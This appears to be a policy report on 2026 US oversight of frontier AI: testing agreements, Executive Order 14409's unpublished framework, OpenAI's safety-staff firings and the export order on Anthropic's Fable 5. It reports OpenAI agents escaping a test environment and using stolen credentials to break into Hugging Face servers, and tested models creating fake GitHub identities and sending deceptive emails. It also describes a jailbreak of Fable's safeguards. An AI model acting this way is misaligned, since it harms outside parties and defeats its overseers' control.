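Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model widely on 24 February, the same day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The public first heard of it in late March, when Anthropic exposed a draft blog post by mistake. Before the launch, the company briefed senior US officials on what the model could do in attack and defence. It told Platformer that it had briefed CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect civilian networks. It also offered to help the government evaluate the model, though Platformer could not tell whether officials had accepted. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* also mentions briefings in Britain.

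These accounts don't give the dates of the briefings or name the people who held them. Tarun Chhabra's national security policy team probably took part, because Anthropic's job adverts list dealing with senior officials among the team's duties, but there is no direct evidence. The dates matter more than the names because up to six weeks passed between the model's first wide use inside Anthropic and its announcement. Trump had already revoked Executive Order 14110, and no federal rule required the company to tell officials anything during that time.

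The briefings helped bring Anthropic back into contact with a government that was trying to get rid of it. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that by mid-April the White House was discussing how federal agencies could use the model. On 29 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials were drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply chain risk designation. The Pentagon had not changed its mind, and the next day Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic.

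### The White House's objection

Also on 29 April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access. An administration official anonymously confirmed this to Bloomberg. Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 companies and organisations, bringing the total to about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

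Officials reportedly worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's use of the model. Anthropic denied this in a statement to Axios, saying "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional members with the government (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). A White House official spoke more generally of balancing innovation and security.

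The worry about computing power is a complaint any large customer might make when a supplier takes on too many others. Security was a stronger reason for delay, because each new organisation gives thieves another way in, and an unauthorised group had already found one. But delay also created security risks, since the companies waiting for access had flaws they could have been repairing. An official whose own agency wants the model is badly placed to weigh these risks, but nobody else in government was responsible for doing so.

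The published accounts don't mention any law or formal order behind the objection, but the White House had plenty of informal leverage. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in two courts and wanted its federal business back, and the White House was writing the guidance that could help it. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that when government regulates by contract, the agency that negotiates the contract gains huge power over policy. Other agencies then look for exceptions when they dislike the result. Both had happened to Anthropic within three months.

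The June expansion came about five weeks after the objection and was twice as large as the plan officials had opposed. Anthropic said it followed "several weeks of close collaboration" with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It did not say that the government had approved. Officials may have withdrawn their objection after seeing evidence that Anthropic had enough computing power, or Anthropic may have gone ahead without their agreement. Either way, the company ended up with more partners than it had first proposed, so the objection looks more like a request than a veto. The government's formal role in such decisions grew that month, with Executive Order 14409 and an export control order on two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

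### What CAISI may test

CAISI expanded its own access to unreleased models during the same weeks. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). A spokesperson told Axios that CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and that these were now updated memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda state what each side intends to do and usually can't be enforced in court.

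Like the 2024 versions, the agreements cover models before and after release. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the tests can take place on classified systems. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on leading models that were still unreleased.

Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers who see only a model's refusals can't learn what someone could get from it with a jailbreak or stolen weights. A thorough evaluation also needs the finished version, to test how hard the safeguards are to defeat. The word "frequently" describes the developers' practice and does not establish that CAISI has a right to the unprotected version.

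CAISI cannot stop a release. NIST describes the agreements as "driving voluntary product improvements", so a developer that receives a bad result may fix the problem, delay the model or release it anyway. The developer could also decline to hand over its next model. CAISI therefore has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the companies whose models it tests, whatever its staff think of a particular model.

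The agreements did have some force, because companies feared what might replace them. In early May the White House was considering an executive order that would give government a formal role in vetting new models. Some officials wanted the government to see models first without being able to block them. White House staff briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans, and Axios reported that the companies were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". A developer that refused CAISI testing in those weeks would have strengthened the case for making it compulsory.

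CAISI's leadership was also unsettled. Officials reportedly pushed out its director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. Burns's background could have raised fair questions about his independence from Anthropic, whose models he would be testing. But his removal within a week suggests that the agency is not well protected from political pressure either.

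### What CAISI publishes

NIST's announcement covers sharing information within government and with developers but sets no rule on publishing results. CAISI's practice is mixed. In December 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it published a test of OpenAI's o1 model that it had carried out with its British counterpart before the model's release. o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested.

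CAISI has also published an evaluation from September 2025 that compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%. Other researchers can check this result because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. CAISI also needed no permission from DeepSeek and had no future access to lose. Publishing a harsh report on an unreleased American model would be much more awkward, because CAISI depends on the developer's goodwill and has instructions to support American industry.

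The UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview show that this difficulty can be overcome. Like CAISI, the institute tests models by agreement, but it published two sets of results on Anthropic's most sensitive model within about a month. It included success rates and the names of the practice networks, and left out details that would help an attacker. CAISI could do the same for most of its unclassified tests, so that readers could judge whether a developer had acted on what it was told.

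### Private evaluators and the Hugging Face inquiry

Companies also invite private organisations to test their models. OpenAI says these assessments provide independent evidence that helps guard against "self-confirmation", and that they have shaped its deployment decisions. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements and may publish their findings after OpenAI checks the draft for sensitive details, according to a summary by Stan Ventures. OpenAI may pay assessors or subsidise their computing, but payment does not depend on a favourable result.

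These terms are better for the public than a test that nobody outside government hears about. But a private evaluator depends on the company even more than CAISI does, because it has no official standing and no prospect of new legislation to support it. OpenAI chooses which evaluators to invite and what to show them.

The non-profit METR had unusually close access in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. Rep. Casar's office wrote that the break-in apparently happened several days before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, which published a detailed report in late August.

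METR could see more than others who wanted answers because OpenAI had given it access. Representative Greg Casar sent OpenAI questions on 10 August and asked for logs of the incidents. In a letter of 2 September, he called the reply "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released the logs (Rep. Casar's office (2026)). A single member of Congress cannot compel a company to produce documents, though a committee can issue a subpoena. A coalition of AI policy groups also asked the Trump administration to conduct its own investigation with independent auditors (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*).

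### The dismissals at OpenAI

About a month after METR's report, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact during the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October. Early reports suggested that the three might have passed material to an outside safety organisation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

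OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", but it has not published the specific violations. It told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

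The three gave their own accounts in October:

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. He answered that "Talking to METR was my job."
- **Wang** said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not act on her request to remove it.
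- **Balesni** believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. He had been working across companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and their joint letter says that he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

In the letter, published on 8 October, they also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the news site The Information. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access.

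The two sides contradict each other less than the argument online suggested. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have sent something that the permission did not cover. Wang's explanation, if it is right, has nothing to do with METR. OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by publishing the rule that Korbak broke and describing the kind of information involved, without revealing the information itself. Until it does, there is no good basis for deciding whether it punished Korbak for being careless or for speaking openly.

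The dismissals may make other employees more guarded with outside evaluators, even if OpenAI had good grounds for every one. Someone who works with an evaluator now knows that a colleague in the same position lost his job, but not which messages caused it. The safest response is to say less, which would make outside testing worse.

### Who may speak to outsiders about a model

Companies need some control over these conversations, because an employee who can send an evaluator anything could expose customer data, unreleased research or an unrepaired flaw. But if evaluators hear only what managers have approved, they are mostly checking the company's own account. The technical contact is often the person who knows that a test was set up badly or that logs are incomplete, and an evaluator may not know enough to ask about such problems.

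Government testers face the same problem. It is unclear whether an OpenAI researcher who thinks CAISI has misunderstood a result may tell CAISI directly or has to go through the policy team's cyber evaluation lead. OpenAI and Anthropic don't explain this in their job adverts or in the announcement of the CAISI agreements. Written terms could name the employees who may speak freely to the testers, list the few subjects they must avoid, and require the company to tell the testers if it removes one of those employees during an evaluation.

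The law only partly protects employees who report dangers. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to retaliate against staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting a substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the matter. It does not cover reports to private evaluators. A researcher would therefore probably be protected when warning a federal agency about a dangerous model, but not when warning METR, which may understand the warning better.

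## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished testing framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Section 3 of the order gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a way of examining the AI models most capable of hacking before their release. The agencies met the deadline, but the White House has shown the finished framework only to selected companies and is fighting a lawsuit to keep it from everyone else.

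### Section 3, step by step

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, even though its testing body, CAISI, already had agreements with the main developers. Under the text in the Federal Register, the process has six parts:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests of a model's hacking ability, and a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
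2. The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
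5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
6. Nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not reach the threshold unless it was also very good at hacking.

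The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, not to the general public. If a developer wanted its partners to have a model on 1 October, the government could examine it from 1 September, and the public would get it some time after the partners did. Press accounts such as O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order*, for the Associated Press, described a review of up to a month before public release. The public could have to wait much longer, because the order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model to themselves.

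The licensing clause stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but it doesn't limit powers they have under other laws, such as export controls. The order doesn't penalise a developer that doesn't take part. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot sue under the order or appeal to another official.

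### From 90 days to 30

The White House first considered compulsory testing for models used by government. In the week before 4 May, the National Cyber Director's office met once with technology and cybersecurity companies and once with trade groups. It was also discussing a framework that would require the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The final order instead asks developers to volunteer, but it covers models for any customer.

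Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May, with chief executives present. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported the next day that the event fell through a few hours beforehand because a top adviser and some technology executives objected. Trump had never been keen on regulating AI, and he said he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead.

The lobbying firm BGR compared the May draft with the signed order for its clients in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). According to BGR, the draft would have let the government have a model for up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows 30. The only other notable change is that it adds the commerce secretary to the list of people to consult.

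Executives objected to a draft, and a version closer to their position appeared within two weeks, which is fairly good evidence that companies influenced the order. But it doesn't show how much of the change they caused. Trump and at least one senior adviser had their own doubts, and Trump dislikes regulation, so he may have wanted a shorter review anyway. It is also unclear whether the objections came through OpenAI's or Anthropic's national security policy staff, through their chief executives, or from other companies.

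### The meetings of 4 August

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the agencies' framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete and said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three.

The next day, White House staff went through the finished text with company staff. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Microsoft did too. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself. The companies that attended agreed to the arrangement.

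None of these reports names the people who attended. National security policy staff are the most likely attendees, because the meetings were staff-level and covered testers' access and confidentiality, the same subjects as OpenAI's advert for a cyber evaluation lead. On the government side, the few readable parts of some later records show that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, took part.

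On the day of the meetings, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration would not publish the framework. The order doesn't require publication, but it classifies only the benchmarking process, so many observers had expected to see the rest. The official who spoke to Axios the day before had said the White House would not "broadcast" a document to everyone merely because it was unclassified.

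It was also unclear to America's allies whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union and Britain did not comment.

### What leaked

People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to reporters, mainly in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The table compares their account with the order.

| Subject | The order | The framework, as people briefed on it described it |
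|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded, with a statement that nothing in the text restricts them after release |
| Timing | Developers can ask about models still under development | Developers should submit models as close to release as possible |
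| Reviewers | The NSA's director makes the determination | Officials from several offices |
| Security during review | Terms on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while customers can use a closed model only through a service that its developer controls. The order could cover both, so the framework narrowed its scope to leave out some open models. This makes practical sense because the open models that worry US officials most come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which have no reason to send their models to the NSA before release.

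The exclusion makes less sense for American open models. A developer can correct a closed model after release, add safeguards or switch it off, but it cannot recall an open model that thousands of people have copied. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, had met Trump and the commerce secretary in Washington the week before the meetings. That shows he had access to them, but not that he brought about the exclusion.

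Makers of open models also disagree about whether it helps them. They avoid a review, and companies trying to catch up with the leaders face fewer obstacles. But some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models because the government had reviewed them. They were also unsure whether they could submit a model.

When a developer submits a model late, nearly finished and with its safeguards in place, testers can see roughly what customers will get. But by then the developer has paid for the work, planned the launch and perhaps promised the model to customers, so it will be more reluctant to make major changes.

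The limit on employees' access could turn out to be the strictest part of the framework. Nolan read it as a restriction on the developer's own staff, who often use a new model long before anyone outside the company does. Such a restriction could matter a lot for safety, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers included an unreleased model. It would also be expensive for a company whose engineers rely on its newest model to write code. But the leaked wording is unclear about whose employees it covers, and it may restrict only the people who handle the copy under review.

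### Which disclosure rules apply

American law has several rules that open dealings between government and business to the public. Most of them barely apply to meetings like these:

- The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires public notice, open meetings and minutes when the government sets up or uses a group of outsiders to advise it. It doesn't generally cover meetings at which officials brief companies or hear their individual views. The August meetings were to explain a finished text, so they probably fell outside it.
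- The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to publish most binding rules in draft and invite comments from anyone. A voluntary framework is not binding, so only the companies that officials consulted could comment.
- The Lobbying Disclosure Act makes companies report every quarter what they spent on lobbying, on which subjects and at which agencies. They don't have to list individual meetings or say what they asked for.
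- The Freedom of Information Act does apply, but with the same exemptions that kept parts of the Pentagon contracts secret.

The legal group Protect Democracy used the last of these. It filed a request on 7 August for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis, and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists the defendants as the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

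Protect Democracy's records request first produced 132 pages from the science office in mid-September, nearly all of them blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The group then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. The administration refused to release those too, despite having reached an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

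The refusal is informative because the government had to describe each document it withheld. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the list, which is dated 30 October and covers 60 pages:

- The framework itself is a seven-page Word document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government offered it as the record on the legal authority for the framework.
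- The other 28 records are emails and a letter to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September. They identify trusted partners that may have a covered model before its release.

The government's reasons for withholding the framework are open to doubt. Officials cite, in part, the exemption for classified information and said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But in August a White House official had defended keeping the framework private while implying that it was unclassified. It may have been classified since, or it may include the secret threshold. Even so, officials would normally have to release any passages they could separate from the secret ones, and they say there are none.

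The government also relies on an exemption for internal deliberations, which protects advice and drafts so that officials can speak frankly before they decide. The exemption is poorly suited to a finished text that officials have already explained to Nvidia and Meta. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that it doesn't protect an agency's final opinions or the "working law" the agency applies. Protect Democracy could argue that the framework is working law, although the government can answer that a voluntary text isn't law. No court had ruled on these claims by early November.

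There is a stronger case for keeping the emails about partners secret. The government compiled the names from confidential customer lists that the AI companies gave it, and publishing them could help thieves, as could publishing Anthropic's own list of partners. But officials could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming anyone. By September membership had become "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, but companies outside the scheme did not understand how it worked.

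Using customer lists could also skew the choice. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get help from advanced models. If officials start from developers' customer lists, an organisation that buys little from OpenAI or Anthropic is unlikely to be on them.

### The arguments over secrecy

People who otherwise disagree about AI regulation dislike the arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, told its followers that the framework is meant to stop companies from endangering the public and that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's policy. Biden's order required reporting, but any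 company could read its terms.

Their complaints are compatible because a secret rule can be too weak to protect the public and still burden a company that doesn't know what it requires. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, added that secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption" and for mistakes that outsiders might have caught. Allen pointed out that this administration had already retaliated against an AI company over limits on the use of its technology. An official who can quietly delay a model or remove a customer from a list could easily use that power to retaliate again.

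*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress criticized the lack of a settled policy as an "ad-hoc" strategy. Representative Lori Trahan argued that the work belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. In June, before the framework existed, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. A written framework should have answered that complaint, but this one is unpublished, so only the companies that have read it know its rules.

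These companies have an advantage because they can plan a launch around the review, while a smaller developer has to guess whether its next model will be covered. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also helped shape the terms that their competitors may later have to meet. But the advantage is smaller than some critics suggest, because most smaller developers don't have a model capable enough to be covered and so avoid the delay.

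Allen's claim that the framework has no "legal authority of any kind" is overstated. Officials don't need a statute to look at a model that a company chooses to show them. They would need one to forbid its release, so the strength of Allen's objection depends on what happens to a developer that refuses to show its model.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models on them, and the scores would no longer mean much. If it published the threshold, a developer could try to avoid review by aiming just below it. The tests might also reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about or considers most dangerous, and attackers could use a list of scores to identify which model was worth stealing.

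A second defence is that nobody has much experience of measuring these abilities. Models are improving so fast that a threshold from August could be out of date by December, and officials may want to revise it without a public argument every time. This is a better reason to publish a dated, provisional version than to publish nothing, since outside researchers would be among the first to notice flaws in a new method.

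Neither defence justifies keeping the rest of the framework unpublished. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, which office runs it, how a developer can contest a decision or whether Meta has agreed to take part.

### Published tests in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute shows how much a government tester can publish. In December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. The network was well protected and had no deliberately planted weaknesses, and both models did original security research to get in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

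The institute also reported facts that make the result less alarming. It had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. With these details, readers can see that the test supports the "Critical" rating OpenAI itself gave both models for cyber risk, but doesn't show that an ordinary customer could use the models in this way.

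In August, the institute had been just as open about a worse mistake, disclosing that models it was testing had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including setting up fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards, and it began building better controls afterwards. If the NSA had a similar accident during a classified test, the public might never hear of it.

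American testing became less open during the same months. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal.

The British results make the American system look harder to explain. The White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol in June, though that model never got through the Zero Energy network. OpenAI has released the two Astra models, which did get through. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as stronger safeguards or the time software makers have had to repair flaws. But the public cannot compare the models' scores on the NSA's benchmark or find out whether officials asked for any changes.

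Britain's access depends partly on Washington. In September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, "Because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The December report shows that this did not end British publication. But the developers have good reason to keep the White House happy, and if the institute has to wait for the American review, it will have less time to find problems before a release.

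### The Clayton task force

In October the White House gave AI policy to another group, the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the intelligence director. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). It first met in mid-October, so the report is due in mid-February 2027.

At that meeting it set up three committees. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, leads the committee on reporting and response. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, leads the one on critical infrastructure, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, leads the one on enforcement and accountability. These details come from Yang Chen's *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

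The group's first message to companies was stern, although AFP's headline suggests a group that would protect them from regulators. The group told developers to report incidents and warned that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael's committee will presumably handle those reports. Michael wrote the Pentagon's case for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic may hesitate to tell him about a failure he could use against it.

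Clayton told CNBC that recommendations on responsible development would come "soon" and in stages, but he wouldn't promise a date. The task force could recommend publishing the August framework, replacing it or asking Congress for a law. Its leaders come from intelligence, defence, personnel management and consumer protection. Commerce, CAISI's parent department, is not one of the four core members Yang lists.

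### How voluntary the system is

The order faced its first test within a month, before the framework was ready. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed. O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the next day that only customers approved by the administration would get GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

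No law required OpenAI to agree to the request. But two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used an export control order to force two Anthropic models off the market. Even without a threat, OpenAI's executives could see what might happen to a company that fell out with the government over a release. The request also went well beyond what Executive Order 14409 describes. Section 3 lets a developer and the government choose partners together, whereas OpenAI was accepting a list of customers that officials had to approve.

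Some of Trump's allies objected. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that America would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Sacks also partly blamed Anthropic's chief executive for telling Washington that Mythos was, in Sacks's words, a "cyber weapon".

Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models (reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

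The withheld emails tend to support CNBC's sources on how customers were chosen. They run from 25 June, the day the request to OpenAI became public, to 17 September. In them, developers submit their customer lists, and officials reply with the names the government has cleared for early access to a model. A developer could perhaps ignore the reply, but the process is much more like an application than a joint decision. The official's denial could still be literally true, since clearing the customers for a model is different from approving the model.

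Soon after Trump signed the order, lawyers noted that its likely effect differed from its wording. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called it voluntary in form but with "mandatory implications". Another legal analysis, on Mondaq, said taking part could become close to compulsory because a company that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Federal contracts add to the pressure. Tucker reported in August that technology companies were pitching ideas to the White House to keep theirs.

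The pressure to take part is uneven. A company with large federal contracts, or one already in dispute with the Pentagon, has a lot to lose by refusing. A developer of open models can't be sure it is allowed to take part. The best evidence that the system is voluntary would be a leading developer that refused a request without consequences, but no such case is publicly known.

On 6 December Axios reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models without announcing it. If that is right, the government may have been using a power that the order says section 3 does not create. But "rejected" could mean that officials refused to clear any partners, asked a developer to wait, or threatened to use another law. In the first two cases, the developer would still be legally free to release the model, even if its managers didn't feel free.

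The order's confidentiality rules seem designed mainly to protect the developer's secrets, so a developer could probably announce a rejection itself unless the unpublished terms forbid it. But it has little reason to. Customers and investors would learn that its best model was late and that the government considered it dangerous, and officials would remember the announcement when they reviewed its next model.

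## The export control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. The order was compulsory, whereas testing under Executive Order 14409, issued ten days earlier, was voluntary. The Commerce order lasted 18 days.

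### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, the access programme that began with Mythos Preview.

Officials knew the release was coming. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped the company attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government the release date several times and nobody objected. Another person close to the company told Reuters that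 the government had approved the release, according to a report reprinted in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of the jailbreak almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June in a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

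Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted by News Times (2026), and threatened criminal and civil penalties. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's researchers. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

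Americans lost access to both models because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, even though the order didn't forbid Americans to use them. A developer that could check might have kept serving Americans.

### The dispute over the facts

By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. On 12 June the company said that Fable had found a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had given the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made for speed and low cost.

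Officials did not publish their evidence. Their account comes mainly from anonymous comments to reporters, including those in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and from posts by David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares Sacks's posts with Anthropic's account.

| Point in dispute | Anthropic and people close to it | Officials and Sacks |
|---|---|---|
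| How serious the jailbreak was | Narrow, and gave no access to abilities specific to Mythos | Allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" |
| Whether other models could do the same | Yes, including weaker ones | Other models do not reach the level of Mythos |
| Whether Anthropic had a chance to fix it | Officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes, without details of the threat | Officials spent hours that morning asking it to act, and Amodei refused to fix or withdraw Fable |
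| How Anthropic behaved before the order | It told the government about the release in advance | It failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June |

Many security experts agreed with Anthropic about the jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and the number later passed 100, according to Fortune (2026).

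Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration was mostly harmless. It is weaker evidence about what else the jailbreak could do, because a trick that gets help with an easy flaw might also get help with a hard one that only a Mythos-class model can find. Small AI systems called classifiers read each request and block those that look dangerous, and Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. Anthropic responds that Amazon's technique got through only part of this margin, and that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. To rebut this, officials would have needed to show the technique producing something that GPT-5.5 could not, and they published no such evidence.

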